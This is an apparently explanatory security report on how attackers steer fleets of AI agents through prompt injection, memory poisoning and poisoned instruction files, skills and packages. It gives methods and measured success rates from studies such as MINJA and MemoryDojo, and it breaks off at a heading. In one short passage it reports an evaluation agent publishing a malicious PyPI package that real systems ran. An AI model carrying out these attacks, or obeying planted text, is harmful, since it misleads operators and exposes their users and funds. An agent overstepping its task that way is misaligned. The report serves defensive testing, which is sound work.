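# Adversarial drift in fleets of AI agents: how attackers steer many agents at once, and which defences address which attacks

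## How one attacker can steer many agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. For example, an agent restocking a warehouse looks up prices, writes to a supplier, reads the reply and places an order, choosing each step based on the result of the last. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes how such systems grow from a single agent with planning, memory and tools, to a central agent that assigns work to sub-agents, to agents that connect over the internet to other parties' tools and agents.

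A fleet is a group of many agents, run by one or more operators, that share inputs, memory, instructions or channels. The sharing matters more than the number of agents, because a single entry in a common memory store can reach all 400 agents that use it, while an attacker would have to work on each one separately if they shared nothing.

Suppose a company runs 400 purchasing agents. The agents read suppliers' web pages and quotations, share notes through one memory store, load the same instruction file at the start of every session, and message one another about stock, prices and deliveries. The company wants the lowest cost at acceptable reliability. An attacker wants the agents to favour Supplier K, and would accept a modest shift in orders if it lasted. Most published experiments tested one agent or a small group, so any conclusion about all 400 is an inference from smaller tests.

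### What an agent reads, and why it cannot sort orders from facts

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Before each step, a surrounding program assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees when it chooses what to do. A purchasing agent's context consists of the system prompt (the operator's fixed description of the job), the instruction file with its standing orders, entries retrieved from the memory store, tool results such as the text of a supplier's page, and messages from other agents. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes much the same assembly for agents in general, and adds that although developers mark the parts with delimiters and role labels, the model processes the whole as text.

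Anyone who wants a lasting influence on an agent must therefore either retrain the model or put text somewhere the program will load it again.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads during a task. The underlying weakness is older than language models. Telephone exchanges once received control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so a person who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the phone system fixed this in the 1980s by moving commands to a separate channel. It groups this weakness with SQL injection, where a database executes hostile text as a command. SQL injection also has a good fix, which is for the programmer to send the command and the data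 separately.

Language models have no such second channel. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible while a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof doesn't establish how often a well-trained model fails, and it may not apply to a different architecture. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the centre advises thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can talk into acting on their behalf. For example, a supplier who can't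 spend a company's money could talk its purchasing agent into spending it.

Developers try to mark the boundary with delimiters, role labels and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering but says they don't create a hard boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current separation methods as best-effort heuristics, since attackers have tricked even models fine-tuned to respect the separators.

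Hostile text also does not have to look like an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two classifiers built to flag injections, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, so that only one email in each pair asserted an authority. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similarly, a supplier's page could state that the buyer's company already has a framework agreement with that supplier. This is true for some buyers, and an agent cannot tell from the page whether it is true for its own.

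### Context, memory and objective

An attacker can target an agent's context, memory or objective. The three targets differ in how long a change lasts and how many agents it reaches.

A change to an agent's context is usually the shortest-lived. If an agent reads a doctored supplier page, the text can influence it until the task ends, and affects only the agents that opened the page. In long conversations, the effect can last longer and spread further. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The catalogue's *Thread* entry covers malicious instructions that work for the rest of a chat thread, which may span several sessions. Where a service offers shared threads, the instructions may also affect several users.

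MITRE's *Memory* entry describes an attacker who manipulates what a model remembers so that the change carries into future sessions. It assumes a database belonging to one user. If a fleet shares a memory store, any agent whose search matches the manipulated memory can retrieve it until someone deletes it. This extension from one user to 400 agents follows from how retrieval works, but how many of the 400 would act on the memory depends on what each agent searches for and what else is in its context.

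The objective is what the agents pursue, and it isn't stored in a separate file. The operator states it in the system prompt, but what an agent actually pursues depends on everything in its context and shows only in its choices. An attacker therefore changes the objective through context, memory or standing orders, and the change lasts as long as the program keeps loading the text that caused it. A defender who confirms that the system prompt is intact learns little, because the attacker may have changed the objective without editing the prompt.

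### What adversarial drift means

Adversarial drift is a lasting change in what a fleet's agents pursue, caused by an attacker rather than the operator. If a hidden message tricks one agent into forwarding a contract but the agent's next task runs normally, this is a hijack rather than drift. If the operator tells the agents to prefer local suppliers, their objective changes, but not because of an attack.

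False facts are harder to classify. Suppose the memory store holds an invented note that Supplier K's main competitor delivers late. The agents' goal is still cheap and reliable supply, but they now favour K. The order book looks the same as it would if their goal had changed, and the attacker gains the same orders, so it makes sense to count this as drift. The investigation differs, though, because investigators can check a late-delivery claim against delivery records, but can check a planted preference for K only against company policy.

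Statistical drift is different from adversarial drift. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) defines concept drift as a change in data distributions over time, and lists seasons, shifts in demand and ageing sensors as ordinary causes. If Supplier K cuts its prices in March and the fleet buys more from it, the data have changed but the fleet's objective is the same. A monitor that tracks only K's share of orders would raise the same alarm for this as for an attack.

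The phrase "adversarial drift" already had a meaning in research on classifiers. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) take the term from a 2013 paper and use it for cases where an attacker probes a deployed classifier, learns its decision boundary, and alters his malicious samples to evade detection. In a fleet, the agents' behaviour drifts rather than the inputs. In both cases, the attacker tailors the change to the system he is attacking and tries to keep it from being detected. Sethi and Kantardzic criticise standard methods for treating drift as a benign change that a model update can fix. The equivalent mistake in a fleet would be to refresh the agents' summaries from a memory store that still holds the poisoned entry.

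Agents can also drift from their goals without an attacker. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective, which doesn't require a hostile party. They told agents to maximise profit for a simulated fund, in a test environment where news, market data and stakeholder messages pushed them to cut emissions instead. All the newer models they tested kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when these models took over from an older model that had already drifted, with its record in their context, several began to drift too within the next 10 steps. Only GPT-5.1 stayed resilient across the settings. Each stock-trading experiment had only ten runs, and the takeover test started from a single transcript, so the ranking of models is less secure than the finding that an agent can pick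 up drift from another agent's record.

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses another label for a gradual decline in behaviour and coordination over long use, again with no attacker. Drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, but this comes from a simulation whose parameters Rath set, so the figure is not a basis for setting an alarm threshold on a live fleet.

Papers on attacks use several more names for drift. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attacker whose documents lead an agent to store unsafe procedures as if they were past successes. The attacker's aim is "persistent behavioral drift" across sessions and later users. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses "memory drift" for the effects of poisoned entries. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), "alignment drift" covers both agents whose experience was unrepresentative and agents whose experience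 someone biased. The deviation develops over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any one step. A defender has to separate the two causes, because an attacker who notices a clean-up can plant the material again.

There is also no agreed measure of goal drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that current testing lacks a criterion for it, that the proposed indices are early and non-standardised, and that telling drift from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem. For example, if an agent switches suppliers after a factory fire, the company can tell whether that is drift only if it wrote down beforehand which reasons for switching it accepts.

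### The names in MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list

Security teams mostly classify incidents using two existing vocabularies. One is MITRE's ATLAS, where the nearest match is *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. In this technique, an adversary manipulates the context of an agent's model, which can persistently change the agent's behaviour. Its sub-techniques are Memory and Thread. MITRE added them to ATLAS in a group of 14 that it developed with Zenity, a security vendor.

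The other vocabulary comes from OWASP, a non-profit best known for ranking web application risks. OWASP (2025) developed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 contributors and published it on 9 December 2025. Three of its categories are relevant to drift. Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) covers an attacker who steers an agent towards someone else's objectives through the text it reads. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) covers poisoned memory or reference material that influences later behaviour. Cascading Failures (ASI08) covers an error in one agent that spreads through connected workflows. These are the final names, as listed in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, but some of Sotiropoulos's slides use release-candidate wording, such as "Memory & Context Injection".

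A single case of adversarial drift can fall under several of these entries. Suppose an agent reads a misleading supplier page and saves a note, other agents retrieve the note, and the fleet starts to prefer Supplier K. The stored note belongs under ASI06 and ATLAS's Memory entry, the changed preference under ASI01, and the spread under ASI08. A team that files the incident under ASI01 alone may correct only the agent it caught and leave the note in place. OWASP's closest entry to gradual drift is Rogue Agents (ASI10). Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections and behavioural drift among its causes, but the category also includes agents that go wrong without an attacker.

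### An inventory of shared inputs

A defender can find out where a fleet is exposed before running any attack by listing everything the program loads into an agent's context and recording, for each item, who can write to it, which agents read it and whether the content persists. The defender should preferably start from a captured context rather than an architecture diagram, taking the full text that one agent received at one step and tracing each piece back to its source. For the purchasing fleet, the result might look like this.

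| Shared input | Who can write to it | Which agents read it | Whether it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier pages and quotations | Suppliers, their web hosts, anyone who can post a review | Agents dealing with that supplier | For the task, or longer if an agent saves a note |
| Memory store | All 400 agents, import jobs, database administrators | Any agent whose search matches the entry | Until someone deletes it |
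| Instruction file | Its maintainers and the deployment system | All 400, every session | Until the next edit |
| Skills, packages and tool descriptions | Outside publishers, operators of tool servers, internal maintainers | Every agent that uses them | Until removal, though an update can change the content |
| Messages between agents | Every agent, and any impostor the channel admits | The addressees | For the thread, or longer if an agent saves it |
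| Order history | The agents, through their own purchases | Agents that consult earlier orders | For years |

The list of writers in the second column has to include anyone who can write to something the direct writers read. Suppliers are easy to leave out of the memory store's row because they have no account on it. But an agent that reads a supplier's page may save a note about it, and the supplier has then written to memory through the agent. *MemoryGraft* relies on this route, because its attacker cannot modify the memory directly and works only through ordinary inputs such as uploaded files and repository notes. In the purchasing fleet, every supplier, and every reviewer on a supplier's page, can write indirectly to a store that 400 agents consult.

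The third column gives only the greatest possible reach. Suppose a test on one agent finds an attack success rate (the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) of 20%. If 400 agents read the same input, the attack will succeed on 80 of them on average. That average could mean that each attempt succeeds on about 80 agents, more or less at random. It could also mean that all 400 run the same model on nearly the same context, so that one hostile input in five works on almost all of them and the rest work on none. An operator can't distinguish these cases by testing a single agent. Until the operator has tested several agents on identical inputs, it is safer to assume that they will fail together.

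The first sources to test are those that many agents read, that keep their contents over time, and that outsiders can write to, even indirectly. In the example, the memory store should be tested before the supplier pages that may feed it.

### Six attack paths

The six paths come from asking how an attacker can get his text into each row. He can publish outside content that the agents read, edit the memory store directly, or compromise an authorised writer. He can also alter the instruction files and packages that the agents share, or use the messages they send each other. Finally, he can put slow pressure on the agents' choices, which doesn't depend on any particular row.

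An attacker can plant outside content without breaking into anything. Supplier K owns its page and can put whatever it likes there. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes content placed where an agent's tool will retrieve it and tailored to common queries so that it comes up often. The content can be hidden instructions or simply false information. The attacker still needs the agents to open the page and act on it, and to save something from it if the effect is to last.

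An attacker who edits the memory store directly avoids that uncertainty but needs access to the storage. The attacker can insert or change an entry. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes a subtler attack, the rollback, in which the attacker restores an old version of the memory that was once valid. In its example, an organisation's AGENTS.md file records which security-review service the agents may use, and the attacker restores the version from before the organisation revoked one service's authorisation. Content checks don't detect this, because the content was never malicious. An attacker targeting the purchasing fleet would restore a list from a year when Supplier K had preferred status.

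An authorised writer is a component with permission to write to memory. Its signature on an entry shows that it wrote the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry is true. If an attacker takes over the import job that loads supplier ratings, every false rating arrives with a valid signature. He may not even need to take over a component or steal a key. When an agent believes a misleading page and saves a note based on it, that note also passes the signature check.

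Shared instruction files and packages have the widest reach by design. All 400 agents receive an edit to the instruction file at their next session, as a standing instruction. Packages and tools work similarly. In what MITRE calls *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an attacker alters the descriptions, parameters or hidden logic of tools already in an agent's environment to keep a long-term influence. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. *ElephantAgent* notes that many MCP clients do not show users when a tool's description changes. OWASP classifies this attack path under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04).

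Messages between agents can carry an attack in two ways. First, an impostor can join the channel. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied descriptor, and the other agents accept it and send it coordination messages. OWASP calls this Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07). Second, a genuine agent that has already taken in the attacker's text can pass it on. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because the sender is who it claims to be. The takeover results of Menon and colleagues make it plausible that objectives can spread this way as well as facts, although they tested one handover at a time. Whether such a message dies out or spreads depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises.

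Slow pressure works by accumulation and may use any of the other channels. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, includes one called objective drifting. For example, a shopping agent is told to prefer cheaper goods, and the attacker seeds product descriptions and search results with text that favours another criterion, such as a brand. Each piece looks harmless by itself. The attack succeeded in 5.3% of cases against Claude-4.5, 73.7% against GPT-5.1 and 92.2% against Qwen-3. One blunt injection succeeded against GPT-5.1 in only 2.08% of cases. The two GPT-5.1 figures come from different tasks, so their ratio means little, but a low score on the blunt test did not predict a low score on the gradual one, so testing only with blunt injections can miss this weakness. The benchmark tested single agents, running on models that newer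 ones have since replaced.

An agent's first refusal is also weak evidence that it is safe. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) reports on a simulated New York in which hostile agents tried to steer others off their routes and towards advertising billboards. Of the agents that at first rejected a malicious suggestion, 84.6% later gave in. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have wrongly recorded most of them as safe. Purchasing differs from simulated route-finding, so the exact share will not transfer, but purchasing agents also face repeated attempts at persuasion because they meet suppliers' claims every working day.

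## Testing how poisoned memory changes later behaviour

In memory poisoning, an attacker causes an agent to store false facts or hostile instructions, which that agent or another one later uses. The delay makes the attack easy to miss in a test. Suppose one of the 400 purchasing agents reads a quotation from Supplier K that claims K is the company's preferred supplier of fasteners. The agent orders from a cheaper firm, as it should, and a tester who looks only at that order records a pass. But the agent also saves a note about the quotation. Three weeks later, another agent searches the memory store for fastener suppliers, the program loads the note into that agent's context, and the agent orders from K.

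The attack works only if an agent writes the claim to memory, the store keeps it through later updates, a search retrieves it, and the agent that receives it acts on it. It is better to measure each step separately, because an operator can't work out which one to fix from a test that reports only whether the last order went to K.

### What to measure at each stage

At the writing stage, the tester copies the store before and after the session in which the agent reads the poison, and checks the changes for the attacker's claim. A search for the attacker's exact words will miss a lot, because many memory systems summarise before they save. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, used a language model to sort what was found into exact copies, rewordings and fragments, and counted all three as stored.

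Testers need to check stored memory repeatedly, because memory systems merge, link and rewrite entries as new sessions come in. An agent that acts on a poisoned note may also save a record of what it did, which adds a second copy of the claim to memory. Yang and colleagues therefore track entries from the original session separately from later ones.

To measure retrieval, the tester records the text that the program loads into the agent's context for each later task and calculates the share of tasks in which the claim appears. The tester has to check the context rather than the database, because the database can hold an entry that its search never returns.

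To test action, the tester compares the agent's tool calls and final answer with a criterion written down in advance, such as an order to K when a cheaper supplier met the specification. K will win some orders on merit, so the tester also runs the same tasks on a clean copy of the memory store as a baseline. The share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted can differ greatly from the share of runs in which it does so at least once, as MemoryDojo's results show below, so both are worth recording.

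### AgentPoison and MINJA

The early attacks on agent memory differ mainly in how much access they assume. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker writes records directly into the agent's memory. Each record contains a trigger, and when a later query contains the same trigger, the agent retrieves the record and follows it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that attackers often have neither this access nor control over what other users type.

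Their own attack, MINJA, needs neither. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. He asks questions that lead the agent to reason wrongly from one item to another, for example from one patient's records to a different patient's, and the agent saves this reasoning in memory as an example of past work. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example and repeats the mistake.

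Across three kinds of agent, an average of 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later test queries led to the reasoning the attacker wanted. The agent most like the purchasing fleet shopped in a simulated web store. MINJA steered it from one product to another in 77.4% of queries with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated queries fell by less than 2 percentage points on average for the shopping and healthcare agents, so an operator who monitors only overall accuracy would see almost no change.

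The memories in these tests were nearly empty, though. The healthcare agent started with four records and the others with none, and Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's queries with only 30 to 50 ordinary ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that deployed systems accumulate many legitimate queries, which a fair estimate of the risk has to take into account. In an earlier, small test of this, Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of patient records, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% on the shopping task. A fuller memory sometimes protects an agent, but operators can't tell from these results whether it would protect theirs.

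### One poisoned tool result in MemoryDojo

MemoryDojo follows a single poisoned observation through a long series of tasks. It contains 155 trajectories, each a sequence of separate sessions in which an agent uses tools to do office, travel, banking or workplace-chat tasks. Of these, 93 stay within one domain and 31 mix all four. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed tasks with an agent whose memory already holds a long history of ordinary conversations.

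In one session, usually the first, Yang and colleagues append the attacker's text to one tool result, and the attacker does nothing more. Every later session starts with a fresh context, so the text can reach the agent only through memory. The attacker's goals include a $10 bank transfer, an email nobody asked for, and a recommendation for a particular hotel. Of these, the hotel recommendation is closest to what Supplier K wants.

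They tested five open-source memory systems, which differ in what they save and what they give back:

- A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes.
- Graphiti builds a graph of entities and the relations between them.
- Letta has a small core memory that it always loads, plus archives that it searches.
- Mem0 uses a language model to extract separate facts.
- Memora stores facts with links to the full episodes they came from.

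The table shows results for agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna in the single-domain trajectories. The poison was unoptimised except in the last column, where a language model had revised the attacker's wording to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Acted on, all later tasks | Acted on, all later tasks (optimised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
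| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

With A-MEM, agents retrieved the poison in 89.84% of later tasks and acted on it in 23.39% of those, or 21.0% of all later tasks. With Graphiti, they retrieved it in 33.43% and acted on it in 23.21% of those, or 7.8% overall. Both systems stored the poison almost every time, and agents that retrieved it acted on it about equally often, so nearly all of the difference comes from retrieval. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session, but its search returns only short statements of relations. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store contained the poison word for word, but the search did not return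 it.

If each of the 400 purchasing agents did one later task at these rates, the attacker would affect about 84 tasks with A-MEM and about 31 with Graphiti. This assumes that single-agent rates apply to a shared store, which Yang and colleagues did not test, since each of their agents had its own memory. In a shared store, 400 agents would add entries that compete with the poison in searches, which could lower these numbers, but they could also save more copies of the poison, which could raise them.

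The averages also don't show how affected tasks cluster in certain runs. With unoptimised poison, A-MEM agents did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45.70% of runs, and Letta agents in only 16.67%. But Letta agents did so in 15.30% of all later tasks, which is close to their share of runs, so in the affected runs they probably obeyed the poison in most later tasks. This is likely because the poison had got into the core memory, which Letta loads every time. If a whole fleet shared one core memory, the operator might see either almost no affected tasks or a great many.

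Optimised wording increased the poison's effect on later behaviour in all five systems, though by very different amounts. In Letta, most of the gain came from agents obeying the poison more often after retrieving it (64.06%, up from 23.59%). Mem0 also kept the poison more often when writing to memory (77.42%, up from 60.75%). An operator who tests only with plain wording should therefore treat the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do.

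The optimised poison was also harder to notice at the moment of attack in three of the five systems. In Mem0, the share of agents that did what the attacker wanted in the session where they first read the poison fell from 20.97% to 9.68%, while the effect on later tasks rose from 7.90% to 21.02%. A tester who checked only the first session would have thought the optimised poison was the weaker attack.

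Deleting the original entry may not be enough to remove the poison. In A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved unoptimised poison got at least one poisoned entry that appeared after the original session. With optimised poison this rose to about 63%, and 13% of the sessions didn't retrieve the original entry. In a shared store, any agent that acts on the poison could leave such an entry for the others, although this is an inference from single agents using their own memories.

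The ranking of the memory systems also depends on the model. When Yang and colleagues ran the optimised poison on GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved it in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.09% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent acted on the poison most often when using Memora, at 48.66%, compared with 4.94% for Letta. Graphiti had the lowest rate with all four models tested. An operator should test the combination of model and memory system that the fleet runs, and test again after changing either.

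### A memory that already holds a long history

Most of these agents had empty memories when the attack began, unlike agents in a fleet that has been buying parts for two years. For the 31 trajectories with a history, Yang and colleagues first loaded an average of 48 ordinary conversations, or about 500 messages, into memory. The fair comparison is with the same mixed-domain tasks without the history, because mixing domains weakens the attack by itself. The paper also doesn't state outright whether the runs with a history used optimised poison, which is another reason not to compare them with the results in the table above.

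| Memory system | Acted on, all later tasks, no history | Acted on, all later tasks, long history |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 2.73% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 14.29% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Memora | 8.44% | 5.32% |

The systems stored the poison about as often as before. The main change was that they retrieved it less often. A-MEM retrieved it in 37.98% of later tasks, down from 69.99%, as older entries took some of the few places in the search results. Letta retrieved it in 7.94%, down from 55.66%, and no agent acted on the poison in any of those tasks. For 400 agents doing one task each, A-MEM's figures would mean about 19 affected tasks instead of 33, again if single-agent rates carried over.

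Small tests can easily miss such low rates. At Memora's rate of 5.32% per task, a test of 20 independent tasks would show no affected tasks about a third of the time, although the same rate would affect about 21 tasks out of 400. Even at this rate, 45.16% of Memora's runs with a history contained at least one affected task.

It is hard to say how much a purchasing fleet's own history would protect it. The conversations in the test were general chat, while a purchasing store would hold thousands of notes about suppliers. Those notes would compete with the poison more directly and might weaken it further. But extra shopping records gave almost no protection against MINJA. An operator could find out by planting a harmless, traceable claim in a copy of the fleet's real store and running ordinary tasks on it.

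A new fleet may be at more risk than an established one. When Yang and colleagues planted the optimised poison halfway through a single-domain trajectory instead of at the start, Letta's rate fell from 46.26% to 6.65%. But A-MEM's fell only to 31.91%, and Mem0's rose from 21.02% to 25.00%.

### How close the later task is to the attacker's goal

A poisoned entry can sit unused for months until a relevant task comes up. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. Their attacker places text in a document, web page or code repository so that an assistant that reads it stores a false memory about its user. They measured separately whether the assistant stored the memory, retrieved it and acted on it. For the later stages, they gave every model the same number of poisoned memories, because models that rarely stored them would otherwise have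 produced too few cases to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, stored only 15 of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions.

When the model itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. For memories meant to change how the assistant talks or what it prefers, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. The rates also depended on presentation, as GPT-5.5's rate dropped when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools in the style of other providers' assistants.

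The next factor was whether later tasks were related to the attacker's goal. The table shows the range across six models for memories meant to influence an agent's actions, when a separate model chose which memories to load.

| Later task | False memory retrieved | Acted on once retrieved | All stages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the attacker's goal | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0.0–5.0% |

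The wide range for all stages combined probably reflects differences in how often models store the false memory, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored it but acted on it in 60% of related tasks once it had retrieved it. In a fleet where several models share one memory store, a model that is good at refusing to store false memories could still act on one that another model had stored. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test such a fleet, so this too is an inference.

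MemoryDojo's mixed-domain runs show a similar pattern. With A-MEM, agents acted on the poisoned memory in 22.34% of later tasks in the domain it targeted and in 3.54% of tasks elsewhere. Varied work therefore gives a general assistant some protection. The purchasing agents get very little, because nearly all their tasks involve choosing a supplier. An operator should test tasks that range from closely related to the attacker's goal to unrelated, and report the results for each group separately, because an average over randomly chosen tasks would understate the risk to the tasks the attacker cares about.

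Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on public web interfaces. ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This shows that the attack works on real products, but these rates don't measure how often it would work in general, because the researchers chose cases from attacks that had already succeeded.

### Memory shared between users and agents

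MemoryDojo doesn't cover how memory poisoned by one party affects another party's task, which is the step that matters most to a fleet. MINJA does this between users of one agent, and *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) shows it happening across platforms. The attack targets ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS keeps its conversation history from all users and platforms in one database and loads it as context for later requests.

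The attacker sent an ElizaOS agent a Discord message that contained invented conversation history. The agent answered only the harmless question at the end, but it saved the whole message. When a different user later asked the agent on X to make a transfer, it sent the funds to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on a test network. In a simpler attack that didn't involve memory, Patlan and colleagues had already got the agent to send them a small sum of real cryptocurrency.

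One defence marked text from outside as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. This stopped the simpler attack but not the false history, which the agent treated as a record of its own past. In a second test, Patlan and colleagues inserted an instruction directly into an agent's database and again redirected a transfer. Of these attacks, signed memory entries address only the last, which requires access to the storage.

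A benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and more than 500 attack cases measured how often such attacks succeed. It places false records directly in the agent's context, so it tests only whether the agent acts on them. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories still succeeded in 55.1% of cases against the most advanced reasoning model tested. That figure doesn't measure the risk to a fleet, because many false records would never be stored in memory or retrieved.

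Training a model to resist memory injection was the most effective defence Patlan and colleagues tried. They trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of the attack, and the attack's success rate against it fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. They tested this defence only on single-step tasks, whereas a purchasing agent takes many steps.

A second demonstration, MemoryTrap, is a method of compromising the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cisco disclosed the method, which no longer works. In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler says a single poisoned memory object could spread across sessions, users and subagents. The interview gives no success rates, so MemoryTrap is evidence that this route existed in a widely used product, but not of how often an attack would succeed.

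Habler thinks the hardest problem to trace is what he calls trust laundering, where untrusted text gets mixed with trusted text and later readers trust all of it. In the purchasing fleet, one agent might save Supplier K's claim about itself as a plain statement in a note on fastener suppliers. The next agent to read the note would take the claim for another agent's finding, because nothing in the note shows that it came from K.

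### Attempts in real use

Companies already try something very close to what Supplier K wants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking the button opens the person's own assistant with a request already filled in, which includes an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source in future. All 31 were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Free tools let any website owner add such a button.

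These are counts of attempts, without a success rate. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Each attempt targeted one person's assistant and needed that person to click. The findings show that businesses have the motive and the tools to try poisoning memory, but not that anyone has changed the decisions of agents that share a memory store.

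*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that experts consider memory poisoning potentially more dangerous than prompt injection because it persists. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. An operator who learns of a poisoned page therefore has to look for what it left in memory. A simple first check is to search the memory store for entries that recommend a supplier without citing a price, a delivery record or a company policy.

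## Checking the instruction files, skills and packages that agents share

A line that an attacker adds to the shared instruction file reaches all 400 purchasing agents at their next session, while a poisoned memory affects an agent only if a search returns it. The added line doesn't have to spread from one agent to another, so it reaches the whole fleet even if its reproduction number is zero.

The line also carries more authority than the same words on a supplier's page, because developers build agents to follow instruction files. AGENTS.md, a common format for these files, lets a software project set an agent's persona, rules and tools. Prompt Security, a security company, objects that the specification has no security model and doesn't separate documentation from privileged instructions. An agent treats the file's contents as policy, even if a developer would read them as notes about the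 project.

Skills and packages reach a fleet in the same way. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. An ordinary software package is code that other programs install from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. If all 400 agents automatically install the latest version of a skill or package, anyone who can publish that version can change all of them.

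### From the publisher to the context

Suppose the purchasing agents use a skill that converts quotations into a common format. An outside developer publishes the skill to a registry, and the company's systems install it. Installing it adds lines to an instruction file, which the program loads into each agent's context.

The registry checks that the account or automated pipeline publishing a package has permission to do so, but it can't verify that the developer is the one using that permission. Package names are another weak point. An SC Media roundup produced with OWASP describes an evaluation agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that encountered setup instructions naming a nonexistent package. The agent then published a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it.

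Registries and security companies scan what developers upload, but scanners that look for known malicious code can miss harmful instructions written in plain English. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill file that instructed agents to send out API keys under the guise of maintenance and to hide this from the user. The file had been active for nearly two months without a single detection. Both researchers work for Google, which sells the AI-based scanner that flagged the file, so the example favours their employer's product, but it does show that conventional scanners missed the file.

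A "safe" rating may also be based on different criteria from the operator's. An automated audit on skills.sh, a skill registry, found that one skill writes instruction files that override an agent's default behaviour and persist into later sessions, but rated it "safe". Some users want a skill to do this, though an operator of 400 agents would want to read the files first.

The installer checks that it has the requested version and, if someone recorded a hash, that the contents match it. Many packages can run their own scripts during installation, with the permissions of whoever is installing them. There are few checks after that. The program loads whatever instruction file it finds in the expected place, and the model receives text that doesn't show who wrote it.

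### Mini Shai-Hulud

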